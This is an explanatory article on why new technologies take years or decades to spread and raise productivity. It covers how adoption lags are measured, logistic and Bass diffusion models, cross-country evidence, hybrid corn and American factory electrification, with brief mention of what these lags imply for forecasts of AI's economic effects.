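# Physical, regulatory and infrastructural lags in the diffusion of new technologies

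## What is an adoption lag, and how is it measured?

New technologies rarely have much effect when they first work. Someone has to turn the invention into a product, buyers have to hear of it and pay for it, and often factories, safety rules and supply networks have to change before it is of much use. Economists call the spread of a technology among its possible users diffusion, and they have fitted curves to it at least since Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn in American states. The delays, or lags, run from a few years to more than a century. They matter for economic growth because an invention raises output only once people use it. They also matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because how fast an AI able to do most human work would change an economy depends partly on which of these delays it would face.

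In the 1930s the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention, innovation and diffusion, and Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, illustrates the distinction with nuclear power. Invention is the first demonstration that a thing can work, which for nuclear power was Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor of 1942. Innovation is the first commercial product, in this case the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began generating electricity for sale sixteen years later. Diffusion is the spread that followed, and some forty years on more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity. The measured lag therefore depends on whether it is counted from invention or innovation, and on which point in the diffusion is taken as the end.

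### Several answers to one question

An inventor makes the first bank card in year 0, and a bank in another, imaginary country issues one in year 10. A tenth of adults there carry a card by year 26 and nine-tenths by year 55, and eventually nearly everyone does. In year 55, the average cardholder pays by card 20 times, compared with 200 times in a neighboring country where just as many adults have cards.

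An adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country, industry or firm. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) also measures the lag from invention, not from the first commercial product. Here the adoption lag is 10 years, and the takeover time, from 10% to 90% of the final level of use, is 29 years. Neither number reflects the tenfold difference between the neighbours, which is in intensity of use, or how much people use a technology once it has arrived.

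In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) also use bank cards to make this point. Card payments per person equal the fraction of people with cards multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder, so counting cardholders leaves out how much they use their cards. Comin and Mestieri convert differences in intensity into years by finding when the United States last had the level that another country has now. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, a lag of 41 years, though Uruguay had long had electricity. Intensity can matter more than access. According to research they cite, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity gap between countries around 1910.

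Other studies stop measuring much earlier. *Diffusion of clean technologies* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, measures how long energy technologies take to go from prototype to a 1% market share. In the bank-card country, that would be about 10 years, with nearly all of the diffusion still to come. Published durations can therefore differ severalfold because studies choose different endpoints, even if they agree on the facts.

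### The logistic curve and takeover time

The share of possible users who have adopted a technology tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula for this S shape is the logistic curve:

share(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t0)))

Here t is the year, t0 is the year in which the share reaches half, and b sets the steepness. The share is measured relative to its final level, so if only 60% of households ever buy a product, 100% on the curve stands for those 60%. On this curve, the share rises each year by roughly b × share × (1 − share). Growth is slow at first because there are few users, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt. With b = 0.15, the share at first doubles about every 4.6 years, and at the midpoint it gains just under four percentage points a year.

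The takeover time follows in a few steps. Dividing the share by what remains gives

share / (1 − share) = e^(b(t − t0))

At 10% the left-hand side is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. Taking logarithms, the curve passes 10% at t0 − ln(9)/b and 90% at t0 + ln(9)/b. The distance between them is 2 ln(9)/b, or

takeover time = ln(81)/b ≈ 4.39/b

For b = 0.15 the takeover time is about 29 years, the figure for the bank-card country. Doubling b halves it. Grubler notes that a technology takes about as long to climb from 1% to 50% of its market as it does to climb from 10% to 90%, the range that takeover time measures.

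A steepness of 0.15 is not unusual. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) fitted logistic curves to several thousand national records and found a median of 0.16, or 27.5 years. But that median comes from fewer than a third of the records, partly because the study excluded any that the curve did not fit closely, and it covers only technologies that reached the market.

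Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that many do not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively they are used. Comin and Mestieri report that, in a follow-up study, the curve failed for 2,084 (53%) of the 3,921 technology-country pairs that could be fairly tested. The most common problem was that the ceiling kept rising. For example, the share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but kilowatt-hours per person can keep rising as people find new uses for electricity.

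By contrast, *Technological progress at national level* (2025), from the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford, covers 27 technology datasets and finds the logistic curve a robust and simple description. The findings may differ partly because each group chose different technologies and measures. A takeover time is most reliable when the final level is fixed and known. When a technology is still in its early growth, almost any ceiling will fit the data, so its takeover time is least reliable then.

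Adoption lags call for another method. Where records begin only after a technology has arrived, researchers have to infer the date of arrival from the shape of what follows. Comin and Mestieri plot the logarithm of electricity output for several countries and observe that the lines look like one curve, shifted to the right by some amount and down by another. They read the rightward shift as the adoption lag and the downward shift as lower intensity of use. Without the corrections for income that they add later, the equation is

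ln(use) = a + c·t + d·ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The intercept a is lower where people use the technology less, while c and d are the same everywhere. The last term is what reveals D. It adds about d/5 a year when a technology has been in the country for five years, and only d/50 a year after fifty, so a line that still bends sharply belongs to a recent arrival, however high or low it sits.

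Comin and Mestieri's average adoption lag of 44 years is based on inferred rather than recorded arrival dates, and the method is rough. To allow for error, they accept estimates that put a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention, and a third of their cases still fail the tests for plausibility and precision.

### Physical, regulatory and infrastructural lags

None of these measures gives a reason for the wait.

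A physical lag is the time it takes to build or replace equipment. It includes time to build (the delay between deciding on an investment and having working capacity) and retooling (replacing a factory's machines and layout so that it can make a different product). A regulatory lag is the time a developer spends proving that something is safe and getting permission to sell, build or run it. An infrastructural lag is the time adopters spend waiting for a shared network, such as a power grid or pipeline system, that none of them can extend alone.

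Grubler's 1997 discussion of zero-emission cars shows why physical and infrastructural lags should be distinguished. Americans scrap about 99% of their vehicles within two to three decades, so the country could in principle replace its whole fleet in that time. But the new cars would need their own energy supply and delivery network. Grubler expected these to take longer to build, which would hold back sales of the cars.

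Organisational lags are the time people need to learn a technology and rearrange their work around it. They often overlap with the other kinds of lag. If a firm retrains its staff while it waits for machines, the training may add nothing to the total delay, but if it starts training only when the machines arrive, the full training time is added to the wait. Some firms also choose to delay adoption even when they aren't waiting for a permit or a machine.

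Whether a lag counts as physical, regulatory or infrastructural depends on who is waiting. A factory owner without a power line faces an infrastructural lag, but for the utility that has to build the line, the same wait may be a regulatory lag followed by a physical one.

### The critical path

When several waits overlap, the total lag is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Adding up all the waits would overstate it.

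Suppose a new plant takes one year to design. The owner then spends two years getting a permit and then two years building. The grid connection takes six years and can also start as soon as the design is done. Design, permit and building take 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 years, while design and grid connection take 1 + 6 = 7, so the plant opens after seven years. Halving both the permit time and the building time would not make the plant open any sooner. Halving the grid connection time to three years would make it open two years sooner rather than three, because the permit and building steps would still take until the end of year five.

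For steps that do lie on the critical path there is a simple formula. Set the original total time to 1, and let s be the share of it that someone speeds up k-fold. The untouched part still takes 1 − s and the rest now takes s/k, so the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from the study of programs that only partly benefit from extra processors.

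| Share of the time affected (s) | Sped up 2-fold | Sped up 10-fold | Made instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times faster | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

If the steps that take up half of a 20-year process become ten times faster, the process still takes 11 years. The right-hand column shows the limit on the overall speedup, 1/(1 − s), which no improvement to the affected steps can exceed. The formula assumes that the remaining steps are fixed. If people find a way to skip one of them, or to run it in parallel with something else, the limit rises.

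### A delay is not always a limit on growth

A long lag need not mean slow growth. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, set this out in a two-line model. Let the best available technology, T, grow at a constant rate λ, and let the technology in practical use, A, trail it by w years:

A(t) = T(t − w) = T0·e^(λ(t − w))

Practice then grows at the same rate as the frontier and stays at a constant fraction, e^(−λw), of its level. For a given lag, this fraction is smaller when the frontier advances faster. If the frontier advances by 2% a year and the lag is 20 years, practice stays at 67% of the frontier. If the frontier then speeds up to 10% a year, practice keeps growing at 2% a year for another 20 years. After that, practice also grows by 10% a year, but at only 14% of the frontier's level.

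Nelson and Phelps dropped the fixed lag in their second model because people have more reason to hurry when the unused techniques are more profitable. In this model, practice closes some fraction of its gap with the frontier each year. If that fraction is 5%, practice settles at 71% of a frontier growing by 2% a year, and at 33% of one growing by 10%. When the frontier speeds up, practice starts to respond at once and the response builds gradually, but the long-run growth rate is still the frontier's own. In Comin and Hobijn's later model, longer adoption lags also lower the level of productivity without changing its steady growth rate.

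Unlike a pure delay, a bottleneck is a step or input that limits total output however fast the other steps become. Suppose developers finish 200 power plants a year. If the only obstacle is a five-year wait for a grid connection, 200 plants a year still come online, each five years late. If instead the grid operator can connect only 100 plants a year, the backlog grows by 100 every year. After ten years it reaches 1,000 plants, and a new plant faces a ten-year wait. An observed ten-year wait could therefore come from either a delay or a bottleneck. Developers can get around a delay by applying earlier, but only more connection capacity relieves the bottleneck.

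Delays do slow growth when each round of expansion has to wait for the one before. In both of Nelson and Phelps's models, the frontier advances regardless of what technology is used in practice. Suppose instead that each factory makes enough equipment for one new factory a year. If a factory takes w years to build, the number of factories grows at a rate r that solves r = e^(−rw). If building takes no time, the number doubles about every 8 months. The doubling time is about 20 months if each factory takes two years to build, and about 31 months if each takes five.

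## How long have past technologies taken to spread?

Studies that compare when different countries began to use a technology usually find lags of decades. Studies that follow a technology through the farms or firms of a single country, starting from about when people there could first buy it, often find that half or more of the spread took ten years or less. A forecast can therefore change a great deal depending on which kind of study it relies on.

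### Lags between countries

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This lag was about four years shorter for technologies invented a decade later.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries, again inferring arrival dates from the bend in each usage curve. For most technologies, Comin and Mestieri first fitted the curve to the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which have the longest records, and then shifted it to fit each of the other countries.

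This method works only if the curve bends in the same way everywhere. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary, they could not distinguish it from the common bend in 94% of cases, though short and noisy records would hide a real difference. The method also needs records that start early. If they start after the curve has straightened, a straight line fits the data just as well, and the technology could have arrived at almost any date.

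For the technologies studied, the average lag between invention and arrival in a country is 42 years, but a tenth of the lags are 8 years or shorter and a tenth are 82 years or longer. Mechanical cotton spindles, which date from 1779, took 130 years on average to reach a country. Steam and motor ships took 110 years, telephones 49, electricity 47 and cars 36. Personal computers took 14 years and the internet 6.

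Adoption lags have fallen fastest outside the West, but the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. For a technology invented in 1820, Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply a typical lag of 37 years in Western countries (among which they count Japan) and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrinks from 42 years to about 3. Allowing for income, the trend lines imply that countries outside the West use the 1820 technology at 55% of the Western intensity in the long run, and the 1983 one at only 24%.

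Differences in how technologies spread may explain much of the income gap between the West and the rest of the world. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, the gap widened about threefold, three-quarters of the actual increase. Differences in adoption lags produced half of the modelled divergence in the nineteenth century, because the rest of the world began to benefit from industrial technology decades after the West did. In the twentieth century the lags shrank, which by itself would have narrowed the gap. If intensity of use had not changed, the income ratio in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

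The model does not explain these trends, however, and whatever made a country slow to use new technology may also have kept it poor in other ways. It also assumes that the 25 technologies are representative of everything people invented over the two centuries. Comin and Hobijn make the more modest estimate that differences in adoption account for at least 25% of differences in income per person.

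### Years behind the United States

Uruguay's 41-year lag behind the United States in electricity is a usage lag, which reflects both when a technology arrived and how much people use it. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) calculated these lags for ten technologies across 185 countries. They could cover so many countries because their method needs a long historical record only for the United States.

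Many of the usage lags are very long. In 1990, 70 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908. In 1970, the countries that were more than 50 years behind in electricity generated too little to keep a 60-watt bulb lit for each person. Countries that were late with one technology also tended to be late with others, even ones that arrived decades later. The correlation between a country's lag in electricity in 1950 and its lag in personal computers in 2002 was 0.82.

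Average lags are much shorter for recent technologies, but Comin and colleagues warned that this might only be because no country can be further behind than the technology is old. Countries were on average 66 years behind the United States in car use in 1990, and 9 years behind in internet use in 2002. Dividing the average lag by the technology's age roughly corrects for this limit. Cars were 105 years old in 1990, so the average lag was 63% of the maximum. In 2002 it was 62% for personal computers (18 years out of 29) and 47% for the internet (9 out of 19). By this measure, computers had spread no more evenly than cars. The figure for cellphones was much lower, at 28%, partly because the United States was itself slow to adopt them. People in 32 of 145 countries used them more than Americans did.

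### Hybrid corn and diesel locomotives

Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, and it yields 15% to 20% more than the ordinary varieties that American farmers used to plant. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to hybrid corn's share of the corn acreage in each of 31 states. This reduced each state's history to three numbers: the year hybrids reached a tenth of their final share, the steepness of the curve, and the final share.

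In Iowa, hybrid corn went from 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Iowa's adoption curve had a steepness of 1.02, which gives a takeover time (the time from 10% to 90% of the final level) of 4.39/1.02, or 4.3 years. The takeover time was 8.6 years in Alabama, where the steepness was 0.51, and about 13 years in Tennessee, the slowest state. Alabama also reached the 10% mark in about 1948, twelve years after Iowa, so most of its delay came before that point.

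Those twelve years were largely a wait for suitable seed. Growing seasons, insects and diseases differ between regions, so breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) found that seed companies went first to areas where corn took up more of the farmland, because they could sell more seed there. Most experiment stations in the Southeast produced little of use until the mid-1940s.

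Once farmers could buy hybrid corn seed, they switched to it faster where they stood to gain more. The percentage gain in yield was about the same everywhere, so a farm getting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre, while one getting 20 gained only 3 or 4. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids were profitable only on better or irrigated land, and their share levelled off at 30% to 60%.

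Griliches admitted that the effects of profit and poverty were hard to separate, because the places with poor corn mostly had poor farmers as well. But farmers on the western plains adopted hybrids slowly even though they were not especially poor, which favours profit as the explanation. He thought personality and education were better at predicting which farmer in a district would adopt first than which district would.

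Farmers could try the new seed on a few acres, and almost none planted all their corn with it in the first year. Industrial equipment usually requires a larger commitment. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) examined twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. According to Metcalfe's summary in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation, and in many cases longer.

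Even after firms began using a new technology, they often took years to replace the old one. In a later study of 30 railways, Mansfield found that more than 70% needed over eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives, and 10% needed more than fourteen.

Profitability and the cost of the equipment explained about nine-tenths of the variation in how quickly innovations spread. Griliches also found that profit mattered in a very different industry, so the general result is fairly convincing. The nine-tenths figure is less convincing because it comes from only twelve innovations, all important enough for major firms to adopt.

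### Are the lags getting shorter?

Several datasets suggest that newer technologies spread faster. In a dataset of roughly 115 technologies, Comin and colleagues found that differences between countries narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a WIPO working paper, extended Comin and Mestieri's analysis to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lag was 41 years, and intensity of use in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced ones. Differences between technologies explained about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries.

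Fink and colleagues report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The second figure seems to be a slip, because only two of their technologies date from after 2000, and these have average lags of 7 years (3G) and 2 years (4G). Fifteen is closer to the average for all technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years based on their country estimates, compared with about 55 years for earlier ones.

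Part of this fall arises because researchers choose technologies that have already spread to many countries, which leaves out failures and recent technologies that are spreading slowly. Cotton spindles could take more than a century to spread and still be on the list, but something invented in 1990 that needs 60 years to reach most countries cannot be on it yet.

Countries that have yet to adopt are also missing, which makes the average lag look shorter than it is. Suppose three countries adopt a technology 10, 30 and 50 years after its invention. The true average is 30 years, but a researcher who checks 20 years after the invention will see only the first country and record a lag of 10. This bias is probably small for mobile networks, at least among countries with usable data. The slowest of the 43 countries with usable estimates for 3G took about 12 years, and the records run until 22 years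 after its launch.

The mix of technologies has also changed. Of the thirteen invented since 1950, six are digital, and their lags average 8.5 years. The other seven average 25 years. Of these, a steelmaking process and three kinds of surgery, which a country can begin at a single hospital, have lags of 13 to 19 years. Wind power took 23 years, electric cars 37 and solar power 56.

Comparing technologies that do similar jobs partly avoids this problem. The table lists Fink and colleagues' average lags and the invention dates they used.

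| Job | Older technologies | Newer technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Making steel | Bessemer and open-hearth processes (1855): 66 years | Electric arc furnace (1907): 48; oxygen furnace (1950): 14 |
| Communication | Telegraph (1835): 51; telephone (1876): 51 | Cellphone (1973): 14 |
| Driving | Car (1885): 39 | Electric car (1973): 37 |
| Generating power | Electricity (1882): 49 | Solar (1954): 56; wind (1978): 23 |

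Steel is the best evidence that lags have shortened outside the digital industries, because furnaces are a heavily physical technology. But the estimates for oxygen furnaces cover only 35 countries, many of which probably already had a steel industry. Cars and power generation show no clear trend.

Some of these numbers also depend heavily on the chosen invention date. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people could buy an electric car in 1900. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, so its two-year lag leaves out the time engineers spent developing it.

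How long hybrid corn took to spread also depends on which of three events counts as the start, and any of them reasonably could. Iowa reached the 10% mark in about 1936. That was 28 years after the geneticist George Shull proposed crossing inbred lines, 18 years after Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, worked out how to produce the seed commercially, and three years after experiment stations first distributed hybrids in quantity.

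The steepest estimated fall in lags is for inventions since 1990. Fink and colleagues find that the lag falls by 5.7% with each later year of invention, about six times the earlier rate. But the only inventions in this group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and operators could put much of the equipment for each new generation on masts they already had. For 2G, only 23 of 110 country records gave usable estimates. The data also count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so it is hard to interpret the finding that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones.

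Cross-country averages are also a poor guide to the country where a technology first takes off. Much of the fall in the average lag comes from poorer countries catching up. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag in developing economies halves for every 57 years later that a technology is invented, compared with every 102 years in advanced economies. In the leading country, the lag before first use may be close to zero anyway, so it is more useful to ask how quickly the technology spreads there afterwards.

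There is limited evidence on whether new technologies have spread faster over time. Cox and Alm (1996), cited by Comin and Mestieri, found that the time new products took to reach a quarter of their potential American users fell over the twentieth century. Most of these products were consumer durables, which a household can usually buy without waiting for anyone else. Hybrid corn seed was nearly as easy to adopt, and Iowa's farmers switched to it in about five years in the 1930s. Ease of adoption may therefore matter as much as the date of invention, and Cox and Alm's result may not apply to technologies that require a firm to rebuild its plant.

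## Why did factories take decades to gain from electricity?

Factory electrification is the best-studied case of a technology that required firms to rebuild their plants. The first central power stations opened around 1881, but in 1899 electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the last three figures, gives a takeover time (the time to go from 10% to 90%) of about 37 years, compared with about four for hybrid corn in Iowa.

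The gains in productivity came later still. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) pointed out that some forty years passed between the first power stations and a clear rise in manufacturing productivity. To explain why computers, which seemed to be everywhere by the late 1980s, had not yet raised productivity, he argued that factories had also gained little from electric motors until engineers redesigned the whole factory around them.

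### Three ways to drive a machine with a motor

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports from the time to trace how this redesign came about. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned line shafts, steel or iron rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

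The shafts also determined the shape of the building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The structure had to be strong enough to hold up the shafting, and owners built on several floors to keep the shafts short.

At first, factories used electric motors simply to turn the existing shafts. By 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had put motors in its basement, near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as it had before.

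In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept running, and architects could put workshops in separate wings. Factories typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so using less coal cut total costs by at most about 0.75%.

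Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Wires can run almost anywhere, so managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done and move them when the work changed. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way, and workers had better light and cleaner air. Factories could be lightly built and have a single storey, because machines no longer had to be near a shaft and the roof no longer had to carry one.

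The motors for unit drive were expensive because their total capacity often had to be five to seven times that of group drive. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, whereas a group motor had to meet only the average demand of its machines, which rarely all ran at full power together. Higher output made unit drive worthwhile. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric driving, and found that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. A 25% rise would cut the cost of buildings, machines and labour per item by a fifth, many times the saving on fuel. These were probably some of the better results, since firms with disappointing ones had less reason to report them.

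Firms could get some of these gains in old buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. But to get the full benefit, a firm needed a new factory. If it put motors into a multi-storey mill, it still had to move materials between floors, and it had already paid for the heavy structure.

### Why firms waited

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes slow adoption before the 1920s mainly to the fact that existing water- and steam-powered plants still worked, which made replacing them unprofitable. Devine likewise found that few manufacturers would write off equipment early, and that power companies had more success with firms that were building new factories. The best electric factories appeared first in industries that were building anyway because demand was growing quickly, such as tobacco,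 fabricated metals and transport equipment. These industries presumably faced much the same electricity prices as others and hired from the same pool of engineers, which suggests that old plants were the main obstacle elsewhere.

Many owners of old plants added group drive but kept much of the earlier equipment. This may have lowered measured productivity for a time, because these plants had more capital without much more output.

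The price and reach of electricity probably came next in importance. Factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 power companies supplied 57% of it. Steam turbines had made large power stations cheaper to run, and companies had joined local systems into regional networks. After about 1914–17, the real price of their electricity fell substantially. Many small firms that could not afford a generator could now use electric motors. But large firms had been able to generate their own electricity since the 1890s, so expensive utility power does not fully explain why they waited.

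Factories also needed suitable machines and people who knew how to use them. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines for unit drive. Engineers were still arguing for group drive in 1926, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. David adds that architects and electrical engineers had to learn factory design one site at a time. The firms that employed them gained little from paying for this learning, because staff moved on and competitors copied what worked. The pace of learning also depended on how many factories were being built, so some of this delay resulted from owners keeping their old plants.

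Changes in the labour market after the First World War help to explain when the gains came more than why they took so long. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war, and then new laws in the 1920s, largely ended this migration. After 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than it had been ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work, hire more selectively and keep staff for longer. The 1920s were also a good time to invest, and firms that built new plants could make all these changes at once.

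### The surge of the 1920s

The table sets Devine's figures for electric drive beside productivity in American manufacturing, with 1899 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64%, although hours worked fell by 5% and capital input grew by only 8%. According to David and Wright, the sector's total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 0.2% a year in 1909–19 and 5.3% a year in 1919–29.

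Recovery from the war, which probably delayed investment in new plant, may explain part of this jump but cannot explain most of it. The average across both decades is about 2.75% a year, still roughly four times the rate of 1889–1909.

Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing. Electricity and higher wages both fit that description, but the figures for capital are more consistent with electricity. Output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together, and output per unit of capital rose most where electrification had gone furthest. If firms had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen in the industries where output per worker rose most.

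David also compared industries, using the growth of secondary motors, a census category of electric motors that roughly measures unit drive, to predict how much TFP growth accelerated in each. This accounted statistically for about half of the five-point acceleration in manufacturing, or 2.5 percentage points a year. Motors may not have caused all of that gain, because a well-run industry might have bought more motors and also improved in other ways.

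### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, later repeated David's comparison with more industries and better data on workers' education, and got a much smaller estimate. They too found that TFP growth accelerated more in the 1920s in industries where the use of motors grew faster, but the effect added only 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in the whole private economy. Manufacturing was about a quarter of that economy, so this is roughly 0.6 points within manufacturing, about a quarter of David's figure. Even after adding the gains of the electrical industries themselves, they attribute only 14% of the economy's TFP growth in the 1920s to electricity. They give more credit to American education, research and competition, which they argue helped firms in many industries adopt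 new methods and drove out inefficient ones.

Their estimate is probably better than David's because it draws on fuller data, though they warn that economists have no agreed way to measure such spillovers. Regressions of this kind also cannot easily account for inventions that worked best together. Henry Ford's assembly line, for example, could run without unit drive, but it was easier to run in a factory powered through wires than in one full of shafts. David and Wright accept that several causes came together in the 1920s and reject a purely technological explanation of the surge.

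Productivity also kept growing once most factories had electric drive. Alexander Field's *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* attributes 83% of TFP growth in the private nonfarm economy to manufacturing in 1919–29, but only 48% in 1929–41, when overall growth was even faster. Much of the later growth came from transport, public utilities and distribution. The earlier gains were concentrated in manufacturing, which fits David's account, but electrifying factories was clearly not the only way to achieve rapid growth.

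### Did other countries have the same experience?

If electrification raised productivity, other countries should have seen a similar pattern. In Britain, TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9% in 1924–37, and every manufacturing group began to need less capital per unit of output. Britain had relied on many small power companies until Parliament created a Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity then grew faster than it had in the late 1920s. This suggests the supply of power mattered more in Britain than in the United States.

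Wages had risen about as fast in Britain as in America, but the productivity gains were smaller. David and Wright think education may be part of the reason. American high schools were producing workers who could easily learn new routines, while British apprenticeships were in decline and nothing adequate had replaced them.

Japan's manufacturing TFP grew by 4.3% a year in the 1920s, about twice as fast as in the periods before and after. Many of its small workshops had never used steam, and cheap motors let them mechanise for the first time. By 1930 Japanese manufacturers had switched to electric power more completely than American ones, even though Japan had borrowed all the technology. This is further evidence that old plants were the main obstacle in America, because Japanese manufacturers had fewer of them to replace.

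Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, doubt that the American pattern held elsewhere. They dispute David and Wright's claim that British industry had caught up with American industry in using electricity by the late 1930s. For most of the interwar period, American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones. Both claims may be true if British factories had adopted electricity almost as widely as American ones but used much less of it per worker. Electricity cost British manufacturers about 50% more than American ones.

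Germany fits David and Wright's argument less well. Its factories adopted electricity at about the same pace as Britain's, but output per worker grew by 2.8% a year in 1925–38, compared with 2.1% before the war. The difference was not statistically significant. In France, growth sped up in the 1920s and then stopped. Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935 and found only a weak correlation (0.22) between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker.

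The British test is not very strong evidence against David's argument. Five years is a short time for a change that depends on new buildings, and electricity use per worker does not show whether a firm had reorganised its factory. But the German and French records are evidence against a general rule that productivity surges after factories electrify.

### Is forty years a general rule?

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (1999) defended the comparison between electrification and computerisation against some sceptics who argued that the two had little in common. Among other evidence, he noted that American factories added secondary motors in 1899–1914 at almost the same rate as the economy later added computers.

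David did not claim that every major technology takes forty years to pay off. He and Wright warned that similar lags between technologies might be a coincidence. They thought the history of electricity showed only that it was too early to call computers a disappointment, and that it could not predict when, or whether, a productivity surge would come. The same caution applies to later work that extends the analogy to AI, such as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

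The forty-year figure also depends on counting from the first power stations, which opened before much of the necessary technology existed. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885, and the alternating-current motors that later became standard followed in 1892. Electricity prices fell after 1914–17, and the surge in American manufacturing came less than ten years later. Japan's cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903, and the country's factories had largely switched to it 27 years later.

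## Why do firms delay adopting a technology that is already better?

Owners of steam-powered factories knew about electric motors long before most of them bought any. Economists have several explanations for such delays, and they disagree about whether waiting is a mistake. Publicity would help if firms wait because they haven't heard how well a machine works, but not if they wait because it would lose them money for now. A technology can be better by every engineering measure and still be a bad purchase for a particular firm, given its size, the wages it pays and the equipment it already owns.

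### Learning from other users

One of the oldest economic explanations treats adoption like an infection. Mansfield assumed that firms learn about an innovation through contact with firms that already use it. If P is the share of firms that have adopted, the share grows at the rate

dP/dt = n × P × (1 − P)

where n reflects how likely a contact is to persuade a firm. The result is a logistic curve of steepness n. With n = 0.3, for example, the takeover time is 4.39/0.3, or about 15 years. Mansfield expected n to be higher for more profitable innovations, and his data on industrial firms agreed.

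On this equation nobody adopts unless somebody already has. In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, added buyers who adopt without copying anyone:

dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product, p is the rate at which people adopt independently (because of advertising, for instance), and q is the strength of imitation. In a 1995 review, Bass and two co-authors gave average values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values a product reaches 10% of its buyers after 2.3 years and 90% after 11.8, a takeover time of 9.5 years.

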